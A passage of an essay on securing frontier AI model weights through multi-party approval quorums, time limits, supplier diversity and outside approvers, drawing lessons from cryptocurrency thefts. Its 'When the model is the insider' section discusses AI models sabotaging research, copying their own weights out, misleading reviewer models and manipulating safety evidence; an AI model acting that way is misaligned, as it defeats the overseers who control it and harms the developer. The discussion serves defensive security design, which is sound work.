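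They will read that list only if it is short. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that would keep it short. The draft, from a non-profit task force that works with security staff from the large AI developers, would put every machine with direct access to the most sensitive weights into an isolated "weight enclave" that holds only the software it needs. Nobody could write code interactively inside an enclave, and engineers would have to test and sign all code before it goes in. Experiments that AI models run themselves would take place outside.

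Approvers can also see every request correctly and still miss a theft. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers could combine operations that are each authorised, and that current accelerators cannot prevent this. For example, an attacker might get approval for software that writes diagnostic files to a certain disk, and a week later for a routine copy of that disk to another site. If the diagnostic files contain weights, the two approvals together allow an export, though each request looked harmless. Approvers therefore need a record of earlier approvals involving the same machines, which a custodian checking a single payment usually doesn't need.

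### Approvers who fail separately

At Multichain one cloud account controlled all the servers that held key shares, and at Bybit one web page misled all three signers. A developer's approvers may likewise share a login service, a laptop administrator, or a manager.

The cost of a shared weakness is easy to calculate. The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a developer requires three of five approvers, and an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of compromising each of them in a year. The chance of compromising at least three is

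10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent.

If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the attacker compromises the interface all five use to read requests, and can then make them approve anything, the total becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1 per cent. That is about 18 times as high. The table shows what different remedies achieve if each interface or display has its own 2 per cent chance of being compromised.

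| Arrangement | Chance of a fraudulent approval in a year |
|---|---|
| Three of five, no shared interface | 0.12% |
| Three of five, one shared interface | 2.1% |
| Four of five, one shared interface | 2.0% |
| Three of five, spread over three interfaces | 0.8% |
| Three of five, one shared interface, and everyone also checks a second, separate display | 0.16% |

Requiring a fourth approver adds almost no protection. Spreading the approvers over several interfaces helps more, but it takes at least three interfaces, because with two, one would always serve at least three of the five people, enough for a three-person quorum. A second display works best, since the attacker has to falsify both.

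That result assumes that every approver uses the second display. If each approver skipped it half the time, the chance would rise again to about 1.2 per cent. A single objection should therefore stop a request, so that one careful approver can protect the others.

NIST, the US standards agency, suggests rotating the people who give dual authorisation, to make collusion harder. But rotation can help a patient attacker. Suppose an attacker controls three people in a pool of 20, and the developer picks five of the 20 at random for duty each week. The chance that all three are on duty together is 0.9 per cent in any one week, but the chance that this happens at least once in a year is 37 per cent. A fixed group of five avoids this problem but gives the attacker five known targets. Rotation makes most sense if the pool is small and the developer screens everyone in it as strictly as a permanent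 approver.

### Two time limits

Approvals that never expired helped the thieves at Drift, and the Ronin attacker used a signing permission that had been needed only until the previous December. Expiry matters for weights too, because the protection from rotating approvers depends on it. If approvals never expired, the attacker's three people would not have to be on duty in the same week, and all three would probably have had a turn within three months.

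A payment is over once the network has processed it, so a custodian only has to limit how long an approval stays valid. A developer that approves a transfer of weights also has to limit how long the recipient has access to them. For example, the quorum might approve a transfer that has to start within six hours, to a site that has to erase its copy after 90 days. The developer can enforce the six-hour limit itself, but it can enforce the 90-day limit only if the receiving machines run software it controls or need a key it can stop renewing.

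Short access grants reduce what an attacker gains by taking over one employee's account. A researcher who needs direct access to weights for eight hours on five days a month has it for 40 hours out of 720. An attacker who takes over the account at a random moment therefore has immediate access less than 6 per cent of the time, compared with always under a standing permission. Otherwise, the attacker has to get a second person to approve a request.

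A developer can cancel every unused approval, as Drift's council did by accident, whenever the quorum's membership, the list of destinations or the approved software changes. Honest applicants would only have to request approval again.

### Changing the rules

The thieves at Drift and Bybit changed the rules once and then no longer had to get approvals for individual transfers.

A quorum is only as strong as the easiest way to change it. If exporting weights takes three of five approvers but any two can change the membership, an attacker who controls two can replace the others and get an export approved. With the same illustrative 5 per cent risk per person, an attacker has a 2.3 per cent chance of controlling at least two approvers, compared with 0.12 per cent for at least three.

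Replacing an approver's credentials can change who controls the quorum, even though it looks like routine support. When approvers lose their physical security keys, somebody has to issue new ones. If one help-desk employee can do this alone, that employee can register keys in the names of three approvers and approve anything. An administrator who can edit the access software alone can also get around the quorum. A developer therefore has to list every way to replace an approver's credentials, change the access software or switch off a limit, and require quorum approval for each.

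Requiring more signatures for rule changes than for exports can lock a developer out of changing the rules. If exports need three of five approvers and rule changes need four, losing two approvers blocks every rule change, and people resign, fall ill and lose keys. It is safer to require three of five for both and add a waiting period for rule changes, during which any approver can object.

One person on duty should be able to suspend a suspected approver, because suspension has to be quick. The number of approvals required must stay the same afterwards. Suppose an attacker controls two of five approvers and uses them to suspend two honest ones. If the rule were "a majority of active members", the attacker's two approvals would then be enough to authorise an export. If the rule stayed at three approvals, the attacker could block exports but not authorise them.

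### Suppliers that can forge an approval

The Bybit theft began at Bybit's supplier Safe, and KelpDAO said it had a single verifier because of its supplier's default setting. An AI developer also depends on suppliers, including the company that runs its login service, the maker of its security keys, its cloud host and the maker of the processors that sign attestations. Any of these companies might be able to produce a false approval or make approval unnecessary.

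Such a supplier is in effect an approver who can act alone. If there were five such suppliers, and an attacker had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of breaking into each, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 4.9 per cent, about 40 times the risk from the three-of-five quorum itself.

Developers can reduce that risk by using fewer suppliers, or by making sure an attacker has to defeat products from two of them. For links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, following a US National Security Agency rule. Approvals could work the same way if approvers carried security keys from two manufacturers and every valid quorum had to include both kinds.

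Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to extend security requirements by contract to their suppliers' subcontractors, and to look into companies further up the supply chain. Such contracts can give the developer the right to inspect subcontractors and give subcontractors a reason to report break-ins, though they don't keep attackers out.

The approval path also includes the tools used to build software. In its whitepaper on confidential inference, Anthropic lists among the system's components the procedure for delivering a model to the servers and the environment where engineers build the protected software. If two teams check a program by building it separately, but both use the same tampered compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program), they get the same malicious program and their hashes match. They need to check where their tools come from as carefully as they check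 the code.

### Delays suit exports better than restarts

A timelock, an enforced wait between approval and execution, would have given Drift's council time to object. Trail of Bits recommends one for large wallets. Whether a delay makes sense for weights depends on the operation.

A developer plans its transfers to other data centres in advance, so a day's wait does little harm. But a server that restarts needs the weights at once. In the earlier example of 1,000 servers, a 24-hour wait for the key would leave an average of 143 idle, or 14 per cent of the service's capacity. Even a one-hour wait would leave about six idle. The delay is better applied to changes in the policy under which servers receive the key, since those are rare.

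Urgent repairs make this harder. When attackers are exploiting a flaw, delaying the fix by a day may do more harm than the delay prevents. NIST similarly warns that dual authorisation can slow a response to danger because two people must approve it. If emergencies are exempt, an attacker could also create one to get the exemption.

The developer can avoid most of this conflict by letting one person immediately make any change that reduces access, such as stopping servers or withdrawing a software version, just as one person may lower an egress limit. Any change that extends access should wait for the quorum. A developer with a dangerous flaw would then take the affected servers offline at once and keep them offline while the quorum reviewed the repair. The interruption would cost money, but far less than a theft of the weights.

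Engineers normally limit the damage from a bad update by trying it on a few servers first. This catches updates that break the service, but it doesn't help against one designed to steal the weights, because each group of servers running the model holds a complete copy and the attacker needs only one copy. The review has to come before any server with weights runs the new version.

A delay is useless if nobody looks at the pending request, so each approver should hear about every pending export through a channel the requester doesn't control. If each of five approvers had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing a problem with an export, the chance that all five would miss it would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent.

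### Splitting holdings and keeping them offline

Custodians limit their losses by spreading money over many wallets. If $1 billion is split evenly among ten separate wallets, a thief who empties one gets $100 million. If each wallet has a 1 per cent chance of being robbed in a year, the expected loss is $10 million, the same as if a single wallet with that risk held all the money. But a total loss becomes extremely unlikely.

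Spreading copies of a model over ten sites makes theft more likely, because a thief needs only one complete copy. If each site had an independent 1 per cent chance of theft, the chance of losing the model would rise from 1 per cent to 9.6 per cent. Developers should keep as few copies in as few places as their service allows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends limiting weights to a few physical locations, because an inspector cannot monitor how a model is used if copies may be running anywhere.

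A developer can still divide its risk between models, for example by serving customers from many sites with a smaller model and keeping its most capable one at two. At most sites, a thief could then reach only the smaller model, but a thief who reached the most capable one could still take all of it.

Custodians also keep most of their money offline in cold wallets, and leave online only what customers are likely to withdraw soon. A model in public service can't be divided this way, because its servers need all of the weights for every answer. The practice works for backups, retired models and models that a developer uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues design for internal use, on a network with no outside connection. Their main example is a developer close to fully automated AI research, whose best models are worth more to it as internal researchers than as products.

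Even an "offline" internal model is less isolated than a cold wallet, because it may answer thousands of employees and programs every day, while a cold wallet may sign a few times a month. Bybit still lost money from a cold wallet because the page that prepared its transactions was online.

### When the model is the insider

A model that writes code, runs commands and asks employees for permissions can act against its owner's security, either because its training went wrong or because an attacker has manipulated it with hidden instructions. Cryptocurrency custodians have never had to guard an asset that might help steal itself, because a signing key can do nothing on its own, so their experience offers no lesson on this problem.

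In several incidents in 2026, AI companies' models broke into other organisations' systems, so the general risk is no longer hypothetical. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect most defences against states to help against it, but their first draft contains no measures designed for it. In interviews by Gekker and colleagues, modelling how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness.

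A quorum needs three changes to deal with a model as an insider:

- Models should not count as approvers of operations on weights. Five copies of one model would probably make the same mistake or fall for the same trick, so they'd be one approver and not five.
- Approvers should not rely on a model's summary of a request if that model, or a close relative, wrote the software in question. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code specifically to mislead the models that review it.
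- The machines on which a model runs its commands should be separate from those that hold its weights. A model that produces only text has no direct way to read its own weights, but one whose commands run on the same server might find one.

Models can also flood approvers with well-written requests, so a developer needs a limit on how many each agent may file.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a plan to collect records of all critical development activity and have AI analyse them for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. This could catch problems that people would not have time to look for. But a model that examines the records of its own copies has a conflict of interest, if it has interests at all, and the same policy warns that AI systems may one day be able to manipulate much of the evidence about their own safety. A different developer's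 model, or an older and weaker one, would be more independent.

### Five operations

The table applies these results to the most important operations. The approver counts and delays are judgments that a developer would adjust to its size.

| Operation | Who approves | What they check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting a full copy | Three of five, from at least two departments, plus one outside approver | Destination, software there, start time and erasure date, on two separate displays | 24 hours |
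| Loading for service | Machines, under a policy the quorum has approved | Attested software, location, number of servers | None; permission lapses unless renewed |
| Research access | A colleague and a weight custodian from another team | Which code will run, which model, what may leave, for how long | None for tools already reviewed; 24 hours for new ones |
| Backup | Two of five to make one; the export rule to restore one anywhere new | That the file is encrypted before it leaves, and that the key shares are elsewhere | None to make one; 24 hours to restore one anywhere new |
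| Rule change | Three of five, plus the outside approver | The old and new rules side by side, and who gains power | 72 hours to loosen a rule; none to tighten one |

The custodian in the third row comes from Thiergart and colleagues, who require every authorisation concerning weights to include at least one person from the strictest of their five vetting levels. The outside approver is more contested.

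Exports could also travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues require this for transfers too large for the narrow connection an enclave is allowed. The quorum would then decide twice, first whether to ship the drive and then, after it arrives, whether to release the key. If somebody stole the drive on the way, the developer could destroy the key instead of releasing it.

Research access would take up most of the approvers' time. If a developer makes 11 exports a month and four people spend half an hour on each, that takes 22 hours. If 50 researchers, RAND's cap for direct work with weights, each ask for access every working day and two people spend five minutes on each request, that takes 175 hours a month. Five minutes is hardly enough to read new code. It would be better to reduce the number of requests. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that almost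 nobody who uses a model needs direct access to its weights, not even most researchers at the company that built it. Most can work through an interface that sends questions to the model and returns answers.

The same applies to visitors, such as outside evaluators. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, uses "third-party evaluation" to mean an assessment by an organisation other than the model's developer. Evaluators who need only the model's answers can use an interface, but those who need to examine the weights should go through the same approvals as an employee and work on the developer's machines.

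### Approvers from outside the company

All the approvers in an ordinary company quorum depend on the same employer, so they are a weak control on a chief executive, who could pressure or replace them to remove a copy of the weights. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" once models can automate AI research. It suggests internal restrictions and monitoring for this, but doesn't mention outside approvers.

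An outside approver would come from an auditor, a public body or another organisation. Using the earlier figures, suppose an attacker has a 2.1 per cent chance a year of getting a fraudulent approval from the company's own quorum, and an independent 5 per cent chance of compromising the outsider. If an export needs both approvals, the chance of a fraudulent export falls to about 0.1 per cent a year. But if the outsider is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, one export in 20 has to wait. With two outsiders, either of whom can approve, the risk rises to about 0.2 per cent, but both are unavailable only 0.25 per cent of the time.

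The outsider's approval has to be required in addition to the quorum. If the developer made the outsider one of the five interchangeable approvers, three insiders could still approve an export by themselves, and an attacker would have one more possible target.

Outside approvers can easily become a formality. An outsider who sees only the developer's page is no more independent than Bybit's third signer. Outsiders need their own display, their own copy of the list of destinations, and either the skill to judge software or access to someone who has it. Gekker and colleagues list conditions for outside security assessments that would apply here too: assessors should rotate, they should not also sell advice to the company, and whoever pays them should not influence the results. Some of the paper's writers disclose that they work for a firm that sells such assessments.

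An approver also has to be present, and nuclear safety offers a model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor, a programme Gekker and colleagues cite as a pattern for continuous security assessment. The inspectors observe and report but don't approve the operator's daily decisions. An outsider who only watched exports and could alert others during the 24-hour delay would provide much of the same protection without being able to block the company's work.

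A government approver with a veto over exports also has power over a company's business, and could hold up a transfer to a customer abroad for reasons unrelated to theft. Arbitrum's users had a similar worry about the council that recovered the stolen ether, since its power was not limited to recoveries. Rules on what the approver may consider, and a deadline after which an unexplained refusal goes to a court or arbitrator, would reduce the danger. A missed deadline must not count as approval, or an attacker could get past the approver by keeping them from answering.

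An agreement between countries could make outside approvers necessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that weight security must be verifiable by another party, so that it holds even against insiders. If a government suspected a rival's developer of secretly copying a model to an undeclared site, it would have little reason to trust the developer's own account of its quorum.

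On balance, the case for outsiders in the quorum is good for exports and for changes that loosen the rules, which total a few dozen decisions a month at most. It is weak for loading weights onto servers, which machines have to handle, and for research access, where an outsider would see a lot of confidential work and understand little of it.

### Whether anyone can stop a state

All the figures so far assume an attacker who usually fails against any one approver. Thiergart and colleagues design for a much stronger one, equivalent to 1,000 specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of anything publicly known. A quorum's value depends heavily on the attacker's strength. The table shows an attacker's chance of controlling enough approvers to meet the quorum, if each is compromised independently.

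| Chance of compromising each approver | Three of five | Five of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 0.00003% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% |

If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting each approver's approval, a three-of-five quorum is no safer than a single approver, and above 50 per cent it is less safe. Requiring all five is always safer than relying on one, but if each approver is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, 23 per cent of requests have to wait. That might be acceptable for exports. The developer would still need a way to replace an approver who never came back, though, and the attacker could use that process instead.

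Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, uses the half-joking term "security doomer" for people who think developers can't protect AI systems against sophisticated states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He takes the view seriously, partly because Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's heavily guarded uranium plant at Natanz with the Stuxnet software, reportedly for about $1 billion. He also thinks no developer is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that halved its speed for security would lose its lead.

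The pessimists can also point to RAND, which expected SL5 to need help from the national security community. In February 2026, Anthropic cited that judgment when it gave SL5 as an example of a safeguard that one company may be unable to provide by itself. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends security at roughly SL4 for the whole industry but says it can't commit to that level unilaterally. It does commit to funding ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

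Brundage answers the pessimists with a narrower goal. He would give up on protecting most research ideas, which one person can remember and pass on in a sentence or two. Weights are easier to protect because they are large, few people need to handle them, and a data centre has a limited number of cables. RAND makes the same contrast in a later report on algorithmic insights, noting that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Brundage wants developers to be highly confident that weights cannot leave a data centre unless several parties approve, and to have well-funded testers check this repeatedly. He would apply the strictest rules only to the few models that need them.

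His evidence that security can succeed is weaker than the argument. He cites nuclear weapons, which nobody has stolen and used against a city, and the root keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Owners routinely protect these valuable keys, but the keys are short, seldom used and mostly offline, like those of a cold wallet. They are therefore a good precedent for protecting the key-encryption key, but not for protecting weights in constant use on thousands of accelerators. Protection has also failed, as in 2011, when intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates, including one for Google, by making the company's own systems sign them. That resembles the first accounts of the Binance theft.

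Other groups are trying to reach SL5. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though the draft says this doesn't imply endorsement. The task force starts with measures that take years, such as shielded buildings and security features that chip makers have to design into their accelerators. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, or whether even two encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link against a state.

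No test can settle the dispute at present. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial testing service can fully simulate the most capable states. They suggest tests run by governments with their own intelligence about attackers, and tests in which the attacking team starts with an insider's password or physical access to the building. Failing such a test would confirm the pessimists' view for that developer, but passing would still leave some doubt because the real attacker might have methods the testers lack.

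Brundage's practical goal is to make stealing a model cost more than building an equivalent one. Training costs are approaching or passing the reported cost of Stuxnet, so a state might well pay that much to steal a model. A state that can't get enough accelerators to train its own would have reason to pay even more. International agreements could reduce the motive to steal. Anthropic says in its recommendations for the industry that parties bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

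Against the strongest attackers, then, a developer should rely most on barriers that don't depend on approvers' honesty or attention, such as cables too slow to carry the weights out in a useful time and machines with no outside connection. An attacker who controlled three approvers could still vote to remove those barriers, unless removing them also required a visible physical change to the building and several days' notice to someone outside the company.
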